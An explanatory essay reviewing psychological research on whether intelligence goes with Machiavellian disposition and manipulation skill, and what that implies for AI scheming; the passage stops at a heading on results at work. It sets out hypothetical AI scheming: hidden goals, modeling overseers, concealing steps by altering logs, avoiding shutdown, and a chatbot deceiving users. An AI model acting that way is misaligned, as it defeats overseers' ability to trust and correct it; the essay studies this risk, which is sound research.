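# Intelligence and Machiavellian skill in humans, and what their separation implies for AI

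## What do tests of intelligence, Machiavellianism and manipulation skill measure?

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how intelligence relates to the manipulation of other people. A researcher might design brilliant experiments but be so bad at office politics that she loses her laboratory space to a weaker scientist with a better relationship with the dean. Most people who have worked in a university can name someone like her. It is harder to find out whether she is typical or just easy to remember, and the answer depends on what researchers measure.

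People who work on AI safety have reason to ask the same question about machines. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) points out that some leading developers plan to have AI systems do AI safety research, and that a system with hidden aims could hand over subtly flawed findings or conceal useful ones. An AI that, like the researcher, was superb at science and bad at intrigue would be a much less worrying assistant. But *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real-world incidents, raises the possibility that as models improve at helpful tasks that need long planning, they could also improve at scheming, which roughly means pursuing unintended goals in secret. Humans are a natural source of evidence because psychologists have spent decades testing people for both kinds of ability.

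### What intelligence tests have in common

People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on tests of arithmetic and picture puzzles. *The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations* (Ackerman, 2018) describes such positive correlations among ability tests as ubiquitous. They aren't logically necessary, since people who spend more time reading could spend less on arithmetic and do worse at it. General intelligence, often written *g*, is what the tests measure in common.

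Most researchers picture abilities as a hierarchy with *g* at the top. Below it are broad abilities, such as fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems), crystallized intelligence (knowledge and vocabulary gained through education) and spatial ability. Below those are narrow skills, such as reading speed. A person with a high overall score can still have specific weaknesses, which could include a weakness in dealing with people.

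Three intelligence tests are common in this research. For the Wechsler scales, an examiner gives one person separate subtests of vocabulary, memory, puzzles and speed, then combines the scores. Raven's matrices are grids of abstract patterns with one piece missing, and the test-taker picks the piece that fits. Because the puzzles use no words, they mostly measure fluid intelligence. The Wonderlic is a 12-minute paper test of 50 short questions that employers give to job applicants. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) pooled the studies that compare intelligence with manipulative personality. The Wonderlic was the most common intelligence measure in those studies, followed by the Wechsler adult scale, so a good deal of what this literature calls intelligence is performance on a very short test.

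None of these tests requires anyone to persuade, bluff or flatter. The early psychologist Edward Thorndike thought this hardly mattered. In a passage that Ackerman quotes, Thorndike claimed, without offering data, that intelligence with symbols, with machines and with "people and their motives" all go together, and that intelligence goes with virtue and goodwill. If he was right, clever people would be better at manipulating others but less inclined to do it.

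### How Machiavelli's advice became a questionnaire

Psychologists have measured inclination the most. In 1955 Richard Christie set out to study people who manipulate others. He found plenty written about the followers of extremist movements but very little about their leaders. Dahling, Whitaker and Levy (2009) recount how Christie, Florence Geis and their colleagues studied political and religious extremist groups and came to focus on how the leaders used their subordinates. The researchers interpreted what they saw using Niccolò Machiavelli's *The Prince* and *The Discourses*, sixteenth-century books of advice on getting and keeping power.

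Christie expected a successful manipulator to have little feeling for the people he used and little concern for conventional morality. He also expected him to be free of serious mental illness and not much attached to any ideology, since he would care about results. Christie then collected 71 statements in Machiavelli's spirit, looked for those that best distinguished one respondent from another, and kept 20. These make up the Mach-IV, published by Christie and Geis in *Studies in Machiavellianism* (1970) and still the most common measure of Machiavellianism.

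People taking the Mach-IV rate how strongly they agree with each statement. One statement, which appears in McGraw Hill's *Machiavellianism Scale*, a classroom version of the questionnaire, is that you should keep your real reasons to yourself unless you have something to gain from giving them. Others are that the way to handle people is to tell them what they would like to hear, and that it is difficult to get ahead without cutting a few corners. Half of the statements express the opposite outlook, such as that most people are brave, and agreeing with those lowers the score. The items cover morals, views of human nature, and tactics. Psychologists use "Machiavellianism" to mean the trait behind a high score, which combines cynicism about others, indifference to moral rules and willingness to manipulate.

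The test is fairly imprecise. Miller, Nicols and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement invariance tests of revisions to archaically worded items*, gave it to two groups of American students and found internal consistencies of .68 and .70. Internal consistency measures how closely answers to the 20 items vary together and approaches 1 when they do so perfectly, so .70 is modest. Researchers have also disagreed about how many separate things the items measure, with counts from three to nine. Miller and colleagues found six and concluded that the scale is unlikely to separate high or low scorers well from people in the middle. This affects how to interpret the results that follow, because noise in a test usually moves its correlations with other tests toward zero.

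Self-report poses a stranger problem, because a careful manipulator has an obvious motive not to admit to manipulating people. Yet the psychologists Kashy and DePaulo describe high scorers as people who openly admit that they will lie, cheat and manipulate to get what they want. O'Boyle and colleagues warn that respondents may shade their answers toward what looks good. Christie also saw this problem and produced the Mach-V, a version in which people choose between statements instead of rating each one. Even an honest answer shows only what someone believes and is willing to do, so a person can get a high score on the Mach-IV without having to fool anyone.

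Since 2002, psychologists have usually studied Machiavellianism as part of the dark triad. Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams coined the term for Machiavellianism, narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (callousness and poor impulse control), in the milder forms found in ordinary people. The three traits overlap, and some psychologists doubt that the questionnaires distinguish Machiavellianism from psychopathy at all. Machiavellians are supposed to be more strategic than people with the other two traits, manipulating others with a purpose and some patience.

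### Disposition, skill and rank

Ackerman uses the psychologist Lee Cronbach's distinction between typical behavior and maximal performance. Personality questionnaires measure typical behavior, or what a person usually does and prefers, while intelligence tests measure maximal performance, or what a person can do under pressure to do well. A correlation between the Mach-IV and an IQ test therefore compares people's inclination to manipulate with their intellectual ability, and leaves out how good they are at manipulating.

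Ruth, an invented chemist, scores low on the Mach-IV because she finds flattery disgusting. When a friend persuades her to play a bluffing game against strangers, she gets a false claim past her opponent in 12 rounds out of 20. Her disposition to manipulate is low, but her skill is decent. Among the 30 chemists in her department, who all play the same strangers, 12 rounds is enough for third place. She then moves to a firm with 29 trial lawyers, where she plays just as well but comes 27th, so her rank falls without any change in her skill. A few years later she loses a promotion to a flatterer and decides that scruples are for fools. Her Mach-IV score rises sharply, but she still wins 12 rounds out of 20.

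When people call someone "hopeless at office politics", they nearly always mean that the person ranks low compared with others. Ruth looks hopeless next to the lawyers, but she can still fool a stranger more often than not. Likewise, an AI system's chance of deceiving its overseers depends on its skill and theirs, regardless of how it ranks among other systems.

Manipulation skill is much harder to measure than disposition. In lie studies, volunteers make true and false statements and judges guess which are which. Good liars are the people whose lies the judges believe. The lies are usually short and have minor consequences if they fail, so these studies don't test whether someone can keep a false story going for months. Theory-of-mind tests measure how well a person works out what others believe, want and intend, often from short stories or photographs of faces, but they don't measure whether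 the person can use that insight.

In games for money, people win real money from real opponents. But the rules are fixed and known to everyone, unlike in an office, and someone good at calculation may win some of these games without misleading anyone. Ratings at work are the measure closest to how people behave in an office. Bosses or colleagues judge how influential an employee is, or employees judge themselves, as in the Political Skill Inventory. The best manipulation goes unnoticed, though, so a rater may well give the most skilled manipulator high marks for sincerity.

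### How to read a correlation

Nearly all the human evidence consists of correlations. A correlation, written *r*, is a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures rise and fall together across a group. To calculate it, researchers work out how far each person's two scores are above or below the group average, in standard deviations (a unit of spread, equal to 15 points on most IQ scales). They then multiply each person's two results together and average the products over the group. If people who are far above average on one measure are also far above average on the other, their products are large and positive. If the two measures have no linear connection, positive and negative products cancel and *r* is zero.

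Suppose that IQ and manipulation skill correlate at .30, and that both follow a bell curve. Someone with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average, ahead of about 98 people in 100. The best guess for her manipulation skill is .30 times two, or 0.6 standard deviations above average, which puts her ahead of about 73 people in 100. That guess is loose, since roughly a quarter of people with her IQ would be below average at manipulation. A positive correlation of this size is therefore compatible with a fair number of brilliant people being bad at manipulation, though fewer than if the two abilities were unrelated.

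O'Boyle and colleagues cite a correlation of .82 between scholastic aptitude tests and intelligence tests, high enough that many researchers use one as a stand-in for the other. Correlations between personality and intelligence are much lower. Ackerman reports that when he and Heggestad pooled 2,033 correlations between personality traits and mental abilities, the averages rarely exceeded .20, even after correcting for noisy tests. By comparison, a correlation of .30 between intelligence and any social trait or skill would be respectable.

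*r* measures only straight-line relationships, so it could be near zero if people of middling intelligence were the best manipulators and those at both extremes were worse. It also describes where people stand relative to one another, not their overall level of skill. If everyone in the group learned a trick that let each of them fool two more opponents out of twenty, *r* would not change. A low correlation is therefore compatible with everyone in the group being dangerously good at deceiving others.

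### What scheming would take

AI research ability is skill at building and studying AI systems: forming hypotheses, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. Scheming is harder to define. Balesni and colleagues define it as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the developers intended. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues use the same definition in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, add that the system must do this knowingly. Carlsmith's earlier *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses the term more narrowly, for a model that plays along during training because it expects this to give it, or other AIs, more power later.

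A false statement from an AI system doesn't by itself show strategic deception, because the same statement can have different causes. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that tells a user strong clinical evidence supports a supplement for anxiety. The model may lack the facts and produce a plausible sentence, or training may have rewarded it for agreeing with users. The statement is strategic deception only if the model has an objective that the user's false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged.

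To scheme, an AI system would need at least five things. It would need a goal that its developers did not intend and that lasts long enough to be worth hiding. It would need to know its own situation, including that it is an AI, that people may be testing it and that further training could change it. It would need some grasp of what the people checking its work believe and what would make them suspicious. It would have to plan over many steps. And it would have to conceal both the goal and the steps, which could mean altering logs or telling a consistent false story for weeks. *AI Deception* (2025), a large survey led from Peking University, groups similar requirements under perceiving, planning and performing, with persuasion and the use of software tools in the last group.

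The goal is the odd one out in this list, because having it is a matter of disposition and the rest are matters of skill. In AI research the corresponding words are propensity (what a system tends to do unprompted) and capability (what it can do when it tries). Balesni and colleagues make the relation explicit by writing the risk as a product:

P(bad outcome through scheming) = P(the AI can scheme) × P(it will scheme, given that it can) × P(a bad outcome, given that it will)

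If any factor is zero, so is the product. A system with no skill at scheming does not pose this particular danger, whatever its goals, and neither does a skilled system that never tries to scheme.

Summerfield and colleagues illustrate the gap between propensity and capability with shutdown. One system might try to avoid being switched off but have no idea which commands would help. Another might avoid shutdown competently when instructed to but show no tendency to do so otherwise. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, accordingly separates the conditions in which agents scheme of their own accord from the factors that let them succeed once they have guidance. The two are easy to confuse. Summerfield and colleagues compare current work on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Herbert Terrace reviewed the videotapes of his chimpanzee Nim and found that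 the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it. Similarly, a model that deceives after being all but told to has shown that it can deceive, but has given very little evidence that it tends to.

Some of the skills on the list are also research skills. *AI Deception* notes that scientific projects need long-term planning, which also lets a system keep up a deception over time. Knowing how to use software tools helps with both too. Modeling a suspicious overseer is less obviously useful for running experiments, so it is a plausible place for research ability and scheming ability to diverge in AI systems, if they do.

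## Are more intelligent people more Machiavellian?

Thorndike expected intelligence to go with virtue and goodwill. Many films and novels instead give their cleverest character the worst intentions. Psychologists have argued for both patterns, though not quite for Thorndike's reasons. O'Boyle and colleagues distinguish an "evil genius" hypothesis, that more intelligent people are more likely to have exploitative personalities, from a "compensatory" hypothesis, that less intelligent people are. The first predicts a positive correlation between intelligence and Machiavellianism, and the second a negative one.

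### Why either hypothesis might be true

The evil genius hypothesis rests largely on the idea that intelligent people face fewer consequences for behaving badly, so they have less reason to avoid it. Someone who lies to her colleagues and takes credit for their work will probably make enemies. If she is clever, she may be better at foreseeing which lies will be discovered, and she can find another job more easily if one is. Paulhus and Williams suggested something similar when they introduced the dark triad. There is also some evidence that dark traits can help the people who have them. O'Boyle and colleagues cite research in which Machiavellians often struck other people as charming and astute, at least at first, and in which narcissists' confidence and energy helped them when they competed to lead.

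According to the compensatory hypothesis, people manipulate others when they lack better ways to get what they want. A man who did badly at school and keeps losing jobs has fewer honest ways to get money and status, so he has more to gain from deceit. In support, O'Boyle and colleagues point out that people with a history of crime or delinquency tend to have lower intelligence scores and higher scores on the dark traits. This is weak evidence about Machiavellianism in particular, because psychopathy includes poor impulse control, which could explain a lot of crime without the patient, strategic trait that Christie had in mind.

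Both hypotheses are easy to argue against without data. Clever people have more to lose from a scandal and more legitimate ways to get ahead, while people who struggle with other complicated tasks may find manipulation difficult too. It is also possible that some bright people manipulate because they can get away with it and some less able people manipulate because they see no alternative, in which case the two effects could cancel out in an average. A correlation near zero would then count against each hypothesis as a general rule, but it wouldn't show that nobody fits either description.

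### What the pooled studies found

O'Boyle and colleagues carried out a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. They looked for published and unpublished studies in which the same people took a dark triad questionnaire and an intelligence test. They left out prisoners, psychiatric patients and young children, because Paulhus and Williams had meant the dark triad to describe personality outside clinics. By October 2012 they had 48 separate samples with 10,313 people, including undergraduates, police applicants, medical students and gifted adolescents.

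The average correlations with intelligence ranged from -.05 to .03 across the three traits, and none was statistically significant. Some studies had found a positive or negative relationship, but 35 of the correlations were between -.10 and .10. O'Boyle and colleagues concluded that the exceptions may well be due to chance differences in who was sampled.

The correlation between intelligence and Machiavellianism was .079 among students and -.043 among everyone else, a statistically significant difference. Both correlations are small. We would expect a student whose intelligence is two standard deviations above the student average to be more Machiavellian than about 56 in 100 students, and a non-student equally far above the non-student average to be more Machiavellian than about 47 in 100 non-students. Younger samples also had more positive correlations than older ones. O'Boyle and colleagues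 warn that these comparisons are based on few studies and that other researchers need to repeat them.

Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, repeated the exercise with 143 studies and stricter rules about which tests to accept. Most of this evidence concerns psychopathy: there were 192 correlations for psychopathy and only 15 for Machiavellianism, from 1,901 people. Those 15 averaged .024, and values from -.022 to .069 fit the data reasonably well. Even at the top of that range, someone with an IQ of 130 would be more Machiavellian than only about 55 people in 100, and differences in intelligence would account for less than half of one percent of the variation in Machiavellianism.

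Michels averaged the 15 results using a fixed-effect model, which limits how far one can generalize from them. A fixed-effect model estimates the average correlation in the studies at hand, and the interval around that average accounts only for the limited number of people in each study. A random-effects model treats the studies as a sample from a larger population of possible studies, whose true correlations may differ. It has to estimate how much they differ, and Michels argues that fewer than 30 studies are too few to do this well. Michels also doubts that the existing Machiavellianism studies are a random sample of any well-defined population.

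Suppose eight of the 15 samples were students, with a correlation of .15, and the other seven were soldiers, with a correlation of -.12. If the samples were all the same size, the average would still be .024, and the interval would be as narrow as the one Michels reports. But .024 would be badly wrong for both groups, and nobody could use it to predict the result among, say, lawyers. Michels also ran the random-effects version, which gave very similar averages for almost all of the relationships in the review.

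A third estimate addresses more directly how much the correlation varies between settings. Stanek and Ones's *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (2023), a statistical appendix to their book *Of Anchors & Sails*, reports a correlation of .01 between Machiavellianism and general mental ability, from 17 samples and 3,247 people. It estimates that the true correlation lies between -.08 and .10 in most settings. That range is rough, since it comes from only 17 samples, but if it is about right, there are few ordinary groups in which a person's IQ would help much in guessing their Machiavellianism.

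Many of the same people are probably in all three reviews' averages, because Michels went through the studies that O'Boyle and colleagues had used, and so did Stanek and Ones. The reviews therefore don't independently confirm one another. *Is IQ related to "dark triad" traits, like machiavellianism, narcissism, and sadism?* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) provides a small separate check from the website Clearer Thinking. Among 701 people, IQ had a correlation of -.02 with Machiavellianism. In the same sample, IQ correlated at -.20 with narcissism and -.24 with sadism, so the intelligence test was good enough to detect a relationship with a dark trait. Erceg and colleagues don't know why those two correlations are so much stronger than the ones in the earlier reviews.

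A small correlation with intelligence is not very surprising for a personality trait. Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022), in *Personality and Intelligence*, pooled data from 162,636 people and found that openness to experience had the strongest correlation of the Big Five traits, at .20. Michels predicted no correlation for a more specific reason. Much of what the three dark traits share is low honesty-humility, a trait from a rival six-trait model, and previous research had found that honesty-humility was unrelated to cognitive ability.

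### The case for fluid intelligence

The most serious challenge to the null result is that researchers may have tested the wrong kind of intelligence. Scheming requires planning ahead and adapting when a plan fails, which seems to depend more on fluid intelligence than on crystallized intelligence, such as vocabulary. Christopher Kowalski and colleagues made this argument in 2018, after testing 128 Polish high school students. The more Machiavellian students tended to have higher fluid intelligence, while narcissism and psychopathy had no significant relationship with it. In *Evil geniuses?*, a news report on the study, Dolan (2018) quotes Kowalski as suggesting that earlier researchers missed the link because they mostly measured crystallized intelligence.

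This study is small, which limits its weight against the reviews. With 128 people, a correlation must be at least about .17 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were .05, a study of this size would usually find no significant correlation, and any significant positive result would exaggerate the relationship at least threefold. Kowalski also acknowledged that the students had above-average IQs. He cautiously told Dolan that Machiavellian people "may in fact have superior reasoning ability".

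He has some support from Stanek and Ones, who estimate the correlation between Machiavellianism and fluid ability at .20, or .15 before correcting for imprecise tests. The estimate comes from three samples with 1,070 people in total. Their *Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities Relations Database* contains research from 1925 to 2013, so it can't include Kowalski's students. They also report a correlation of .13 with induction, the part of fluid ability that involves working out a rule from examples. That figure comes from four samples with 72,153 people in total, but one sample probably supplies nearly all of them, since several other traits in the same table have totals between 72,000 and 74,000. A sample that large makes chance a very unlikely explanation, but it can't show whether the result would hold for other people or another questionnaire.

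Other researchers have started to cite the link. Stefanova, Scheepers and colleagues (2024), in *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress*, mention both Kowalski's study and Stanek and Ones's estimate in reviewing the evidence on dark traits and intelligence. Their own experiment was mainly about narcissism. It tracked the eye movements of 54 adults as they solved Raven's matrices, and that sample is too small to settle a dispute about correlations of this size.

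The true figure may well be lower than .20. General ability tests include a good deal of reasoning, so if Machiavellians were clearly better at reasoning, they should also do somewhat better on those tests, unless they were worse at something else the tests include. But the correlation with general ability is .01. Michels also examined nonverbal tests such as Raven's matrices separately and found no meaningful difference between the results for general, verbal and nonverbal intelligence.

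Other traits that Stanek and Ones studied make the result even stranger. Two of the three components of Machiavellianism are cynicism and a willingness to manipulate, and Stanek and Ones have separate estimates for rough opposites of both, trust and being non-manipulative.

| Trait | General mental ability | Fluid ability | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | .01 (17 samples, 3,247 people) | .20 (3 samples, 1,070 people) | .13 (4 samples, 72,153 people) |
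| Being non-manipulative | -.02 (46 samples, 14,658 people) | .09 (53 samples, 71,738 people) | .08 (132 samples, 123,436 people) |
| Trust | .09 (67 samples, 22,517 people) | .11 (57 samples, 73,151 people) | .15 (149 samples, 131,986 people) |

Across more than 50 samples for each trait, people with higher fluid ability describe themselves on average as slightly less manipulative and slightly more trusting. Manipulativeness and distrust are two of the three components of Machiavellianism, so it is hard to see why Machiavellianism would rise with fluid ability.

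Perhaps the third ingredient, indifference to moral rules, is responsible. Stanek and Ones find a correlation of .10 between fluid ability and independence from conventions and other people, based on 41 samples and 41,406 people. A bright teenager may disagree with a sweeping statement about honesty just because she is skeptical of sweeping statements, but her answer still raises her score on a Machiavellianism questionnaire. This is speculation. Testing it would require results for the separate parts of the questionnaire, and O'Boyle and colleagues found too few studies that reported them.

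Age could also be part of the explanation. O'Boyle and colleagues found more positive correlations in younger samples, and Kowalski's participants were in high school, so his result may have as much to do with youth as with fluid intelligence. Chance is another possible explanation, at least for the estimate from three samples. Stanek and Ones studied 79 personality traits and 97 abilities. With 7,663 possible pairs, some of the estimates based on only a few samples will be far from the true value.

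A weak positive link between Machiavellianism and fluid reasoning, mainly among young people, would fit most of these results. Even if the correlation were .20, there would be many exceptions. With that correlation, we would expect someone two standard deviations above average in fluid ability to be more Machiavellian than about 66 people in 100.

### Weaknesses that the studies share

Nearly all the evidence on Machiavellianism is self-report, so dishonest answers could hide a real "evil genius" effect, meaning a positive correlation between intelligence and Machiavellianism. If intelligent manipulators are quicker to see what a questionnaire is for, they can give more innocent answers than less intelligent manipulators do. Their scores would then be too low, and the correlation could disappear. The temptation to lie presumably depends on the stakes. A student who fills in an anonymous form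 for course credit gains little by lying, whereas someone applying to join the police has a strong reason to look honest.

This problem is hard to avoid. O'Boyle and colleagues recommend asking people who know the participants to rate them, but a good manipulator may have fooled those people too. Stanek and Ones left out such ratings to avoid mixing two kinds of measurement. Researchers can also make participants choose between statements, as Christie's Mach-V does. But *Of Anchors & Sails* cites evidence that some tests of this kind demand more thought and therefore correlate more strongly with cognitive ability. Intelligent people might then get different scores merely because they are better at taking the test.

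Research on psychopathy suggests that the null result for manipulativeness doesn't depend entirely on self-reports. Most of the psychopathy studies that Michels collected used the Psychopathy Checklist, which a trained assessor fills in from an interview and case records. The small negative correlation between psychopathy and intelligence, about -.08 across 34,253 people, seems to come from the items about impulsiveness and crime. The items about superficial charm, grandiosity and manipulating others were unrelated to intelligence. However, the checklist is mostly used with offenders, so these studies are unlikely to include manipulators who haven't been caught.

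The samples are also geographically narrow. O'Boyle and colleagues had data from four countries, but nearly all their studies took place in the United States or Canada, and they couldn't test whether culture made a difference. They found more variation between studies than chance would produce, and could explain only part of it. They suspect the relationship might be quite strong in some occupations, especially those where success depends on handling people well. If so, an average over undergraduates would be a poor estimate of the relationship among politicians or sales managers.

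They also suggest that the relationship may be curved, with people who have moderate levels of the dark traits being the most intelligent and those at both extremes less so. Michels tested for a curve using the original scores of 966 people, but only for psychopathy, because there were too few Machiavellianism studies and they had used too many different tests. A straight line explained about 10 percent of the variation in IQ and curved lines about 11 percent, so the curve added almost nothing.

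In that analysis, Michels also found a correlation of around -.1 between psychopathy and IQ in most of the seven data sets, but a correlation of -.32 after combining everyone into one group. Averages of separate studies can therefore miss a relationship if each study covers only a narrow range of people. We can't rule out from the averages alone that something similar has happened with Machiavellianism.

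A strong relationship in the general population still looks unlikely. Three overlapping reviews and the separate sample of 701 people would all have to have missed it, and most of the known problems would have to bias the results in the same direction to hide it. As far as anyone has shown, highly intelligent people are about as likely as anyone else to be cynical and willing to manipulate others. This supports neither Thorndike's hope that intelligence would bring goodwill nor the stereotype of the evil genius.

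All of this concerns the disposition to manipulate, and skill is still an open question. Michels expects readers to ask how people with dark traits manipulate others so effectively if they are no more intelligent than anyone else, and replies that there is no convincing evidence that they are effective manipulators.

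## Do people with Machiavellian personalities manipulate others well?

People with high Mach-IV scores have ordinary IQs, which would be strong evidence that manipulating people doesn't take much intelligence if they were reliably the best manipulators. But if Michels is right to doubt their skill, their IQs are very weak evidence about what manipulation takes.

If intelligence and Machiavellianism are uncorrelated, and Machiavellianism and manipulation skill have a correlation of *r*, then the correlation between intelligence and skill can't be higher than the square root of 1 - *r*². That maximum is .44 if *r* is .90, but .98 if *r* is only .20. The near-zero correlation between intelligence and Machiavellianism therefore limits the link between intelligence and skill only if the most Machiavellian people are also, with few exceptions, the most skilled.

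### Games that high scorers won

Christie and Geis thought high scorers were good at manipulating people, and *Studies in Machiavellianism* describes several games in which they came out ahead. The best known is the ten-dollar game. An experimenter put ten one-dollar bills on a table in front of three people, one with a high Machiavellianism score, one with a middling score and one with a low one. The money would go to any two of them who could agree on how to divide it, and the third would get nothing. No early deal was safe, because the person left out could always offer one of the partners a bigger share.

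High scorers won an average of $5.57, middling scorers $3.14 and low scorers $1.29. If the trait made no difference, everyone would average about $3.33. A player who got into every winning pair and always split the money evenly would average $5, so the high scorers must have persuaded some partners to accept less than half.

Only a handful of groups played, but other games had similar results. In one that Geis called the con game, three players made and broke alliances to advance along a board, using cards that gave some of them more power than others. High scorers did best, and their lead grew when players kept their cards hidden and could bluff about them. In another, students played legislators and bargained for votes. High scorers did better than low scorers when the bills concerned subjects the students felt strongly about, but not when the bills were trivial.

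Christie and Geis concluded that high scorers have an advantage under three conditions. The players must meet face to face. They must be free to improvise, choosing what to say and when. And the situation must stir emotions unrelated to winning, because these distract low scorers more. For example, a low scorer who cares about a bill may spend her time defending it while a high scorer counts votes.

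The Hungarian psychologist Tamas Bereczkei has more recently argued that Machiavellians succeed through tactical flexibility: they watch what other people do and change tactics to suit. In a 2012 experiment he ran with Andrea Czibor, students played a game in which each member of a group decides how much money to pay into a shared fund. High scorers finished with more money than low scorers, and their payments depended more on what the other players had done. The winnings alone are weak evidence of skill, since anyone who keeps their money while others pay in ends up richer. Adjusting to the other players is better evidence, because it requires watching them and drawing the right conclusion.

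### Lying when everyone has to

In these games, the players chose whether to mislead or abandon anyone. Wright, Berry and colleagues removed that choice in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive* (2015). They had 75 adults fill in the Mach-IV and other questionnaires, then play a lying game in circles of five. On each turn, one player spoke for 20 to 30 seconds, following instructions on a tablet that specified a topic, such as nuclear power or animal testing, and whether to give a real opinion or fake one. The other four judged whether the speaker was lying. Each player told eight lies and eight truths, and those who were best at lying or at detecting lies won £50 prizes.

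The researchers measured lying skill by how poorly listeners could tell a speaker's lies from the same speaker's truths. Lying skill had a correlation of about .10 with Machiavellianism, which was not statistically significant. Skill at detecting other people's lies had a correlation of -.03 with Machiavellianism. Narcissism and psychopathy made no significant difference either.

This is weaker evidence of no relationship than it may seem. With 75 people, any true correlation between about -.13 and .32 would fit the result for lying reasonably well. Eight lies per person is also a small sample for measuring ability. Listeners were right only 51.5 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing, so the typical player could lie about an opinion for half a minute with little risk of being caught. Any advantage high scorers have may appear only with lies that are harder to tell convincingly.

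Wright and colleagues found that people who considered lying more acceptable were better at it, with a correlation of about .25. They suggest that these people lie more often and improve with practice. Machiavellians also tended to find lying acceptable, so one might have expected them to be better liars too. But the researchers tested 20 correlations between personality and performance and found only two that were significant, when chance alone would produce about one.

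Earlier experiments had mixed results. Wright and colleagues describe an experiment by Exline and others in which people who scored high on Machiavellianism lied more convincingly, but they also describe five later studies that did not find this. DePaulo and Rosenthal found that observers watching videos were less likely to catch high scorers lying, but Manstead and others could not replicate the result. Geis and Moon found that high scorers were better liars but not better lie detectors. A meta-analysis of this older work found no evidence that Machiavellians are especially skilled at deception, and neither did a 2020 experiment by Michels and colleagues.

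Perhaps volunteers in a university laboratory haven't had enough practice for a difference to appear. *Dark Personality and Interpersonal Deception in Prison* (Turi et al., 2025) used the same kind of game in a setting where people have more reason to deceive one another. It compared 80 inmates of a maximum-security prison in Romania with 60 people from the general community. Players sat in groups of six and drew cards to determine whether they would lie or tell the truth about their opinions. Each then spoke for about 20 seconds while the others rated how believable they were.

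Turi and her colleagues measured the Dark Factor, a general tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense and to find justifications for doing so. It is broader than what the Mach-IV measures, and deceitfulness is one of its themes. In *Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals*, Dolan (2025) quotes two of the researchers as saying that such traits played no role in the deception abilities of the community group. Among prisoners, those who scored higher on the Dark Factor or on interpersonal manipulation were worse at spotting lies. Prisoners who had trouble describing their own feelings were both less convincing liars and worse lie detectors. Repeat offenders were slightly better than others at detecting lies, so practice may help.

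### What high scorers believe about themselves

High scorers do think they lie well. In several studies cited in *Inhibition and cognitive workload during deception about planned behavior* (Scheuble-Cabrera, Voltz and Beauducel, 2026), high scorers rated their lying ability higher than other people rated theirs, and said they found lying less effortful and felt less guilty about it. This confidence may be poor evidence of skill. Markowitz (2024), in *Self and other-perceived deception detection abilities are highly correlated*, found that people's ratings of their own ability to detect lies were unrelated to how well they did on a test. People may judge their ability to tell lies just as badly, especially since liars often don't learn whether they were believed.

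Scheuble-Cabrera and colleagues tested the claim about effort directly. They asked 114 people which of 168 things they wanted to do in life, such as having children or learning an instrument. A few days later, the participants pressed buttons to say whether they planned to do the things they had felt most strongly about, lying in some blocks of questions and telling the truth in others. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity as they answered. Lies took about a quarter of a second longer than truths and led to more mistakes. Brain signals associated with mental effort and with holding back the true answer also differed between lies and truths.

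The differences in those signals were about as large in high scorers as in low scorers, so lying seems to have been equally demanding for both groups. Low scorers may have had to monitor themselves more, based on a third signal associated with keeping track of one's goals, but this effect was only marginally significant and appeared on only some of the Machiavellianism scales. The experiment also had none of Christie and Geis's three conditions. Participants lied to a computer by pressing one of two buttons and gained nothing by lying well. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the idea that Machiavellians generally find lying easy than against the idea that they do well in a tense negotiation.

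### Understanding other people's feelings

A manipulator presumably needs to know how other people feel. *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits* (Miao, Humphrey and colleagues, 2018) pooled 13 samples with 4,748 people and estimated a correlation of -.29 between Machiavellianism and emotional intelligence, the ability to recognize and manage emotions in oneself and others. After correcting for measurement error, the correlation was -.27 in studies that asked people to describe their own emotional intelligence and -.31 in studies that used tests with right and wrong answers. With a correlation of -.31, we would expect someone two standard deviations above average in Machiavellianism to be more emotionally intelligent than about 27 people in 100.

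That relationship is much stronger than any the reviews found between Machiavellianism and general intelligence, and it goes against the picture of the Machiavellian as a master manipulator. A cynic may lose marks for choosing unpopular answers about how to handle a friend's feelings, even if the popular answers are no more effective. But this effect would have to be large to hide a real advantage.

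Research on empathy gives a weaker result. In *Cold hearts and dark minds*, Shukla and Upadhyay (2025) reviewed 14 studies with 5,328 people. Machiavellianism correlated at -.089 with cognitive empathy (understanding what others feel) and -.291 with affective empathy (feeling it with them). All the studies measured empathy by questionnaire, and they mention earlier evidence that such questionnaires reflect people's motivation to empathize more than their ability. A low cognitive empathy score could therefore mean that Machiavellians don't try to work out what others feel unless they stand to gain from it.

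Low affective empathy might even help a manipulator. Someone who shares her victim's distress is more likely to stop, and in an argument she may be more easily distracted by what everyone is feeling. A manipulator therefore needs cognitive empathy, which Machiavellians lack less than affective empathy.

Al Aïn, Carré and colleagues (2013), in *What is the emotional core of the multidimensional Machiavellian personality trait?*, tested performance instead. They showed 107 young French adults 36 photographs of people's eyes and asked which of four words best described what each person was thinking or feeling. More Machiavellian participants did worse, with a correlation of -.25. The correlation was -.30 for the questionnaire items about a cynical view of human nature, but only -.12 for the items about using deceit. Seeing everyone as selfish may lead people to misread faces, and being comfortable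 with lying needn't have that effect. With so few participants, though, the difference between those two correlations could easily be due to chance.

Other research on theory of mind is inconsistent. Al Aïn and colleagues cite authors who describe Machiavellians as excellent mind readers, a study by Lyons and others that found a negative correlation between Machiavellianism and theory of mind, and one by Paal and Bereczkei that found no correlation. Bereczkei is nevertheless among the main defenders of Machiavellian skill. If high scorers adapt well to other players without being better at working out what people think, they may be paying closer attention to what people do.

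### Results at work

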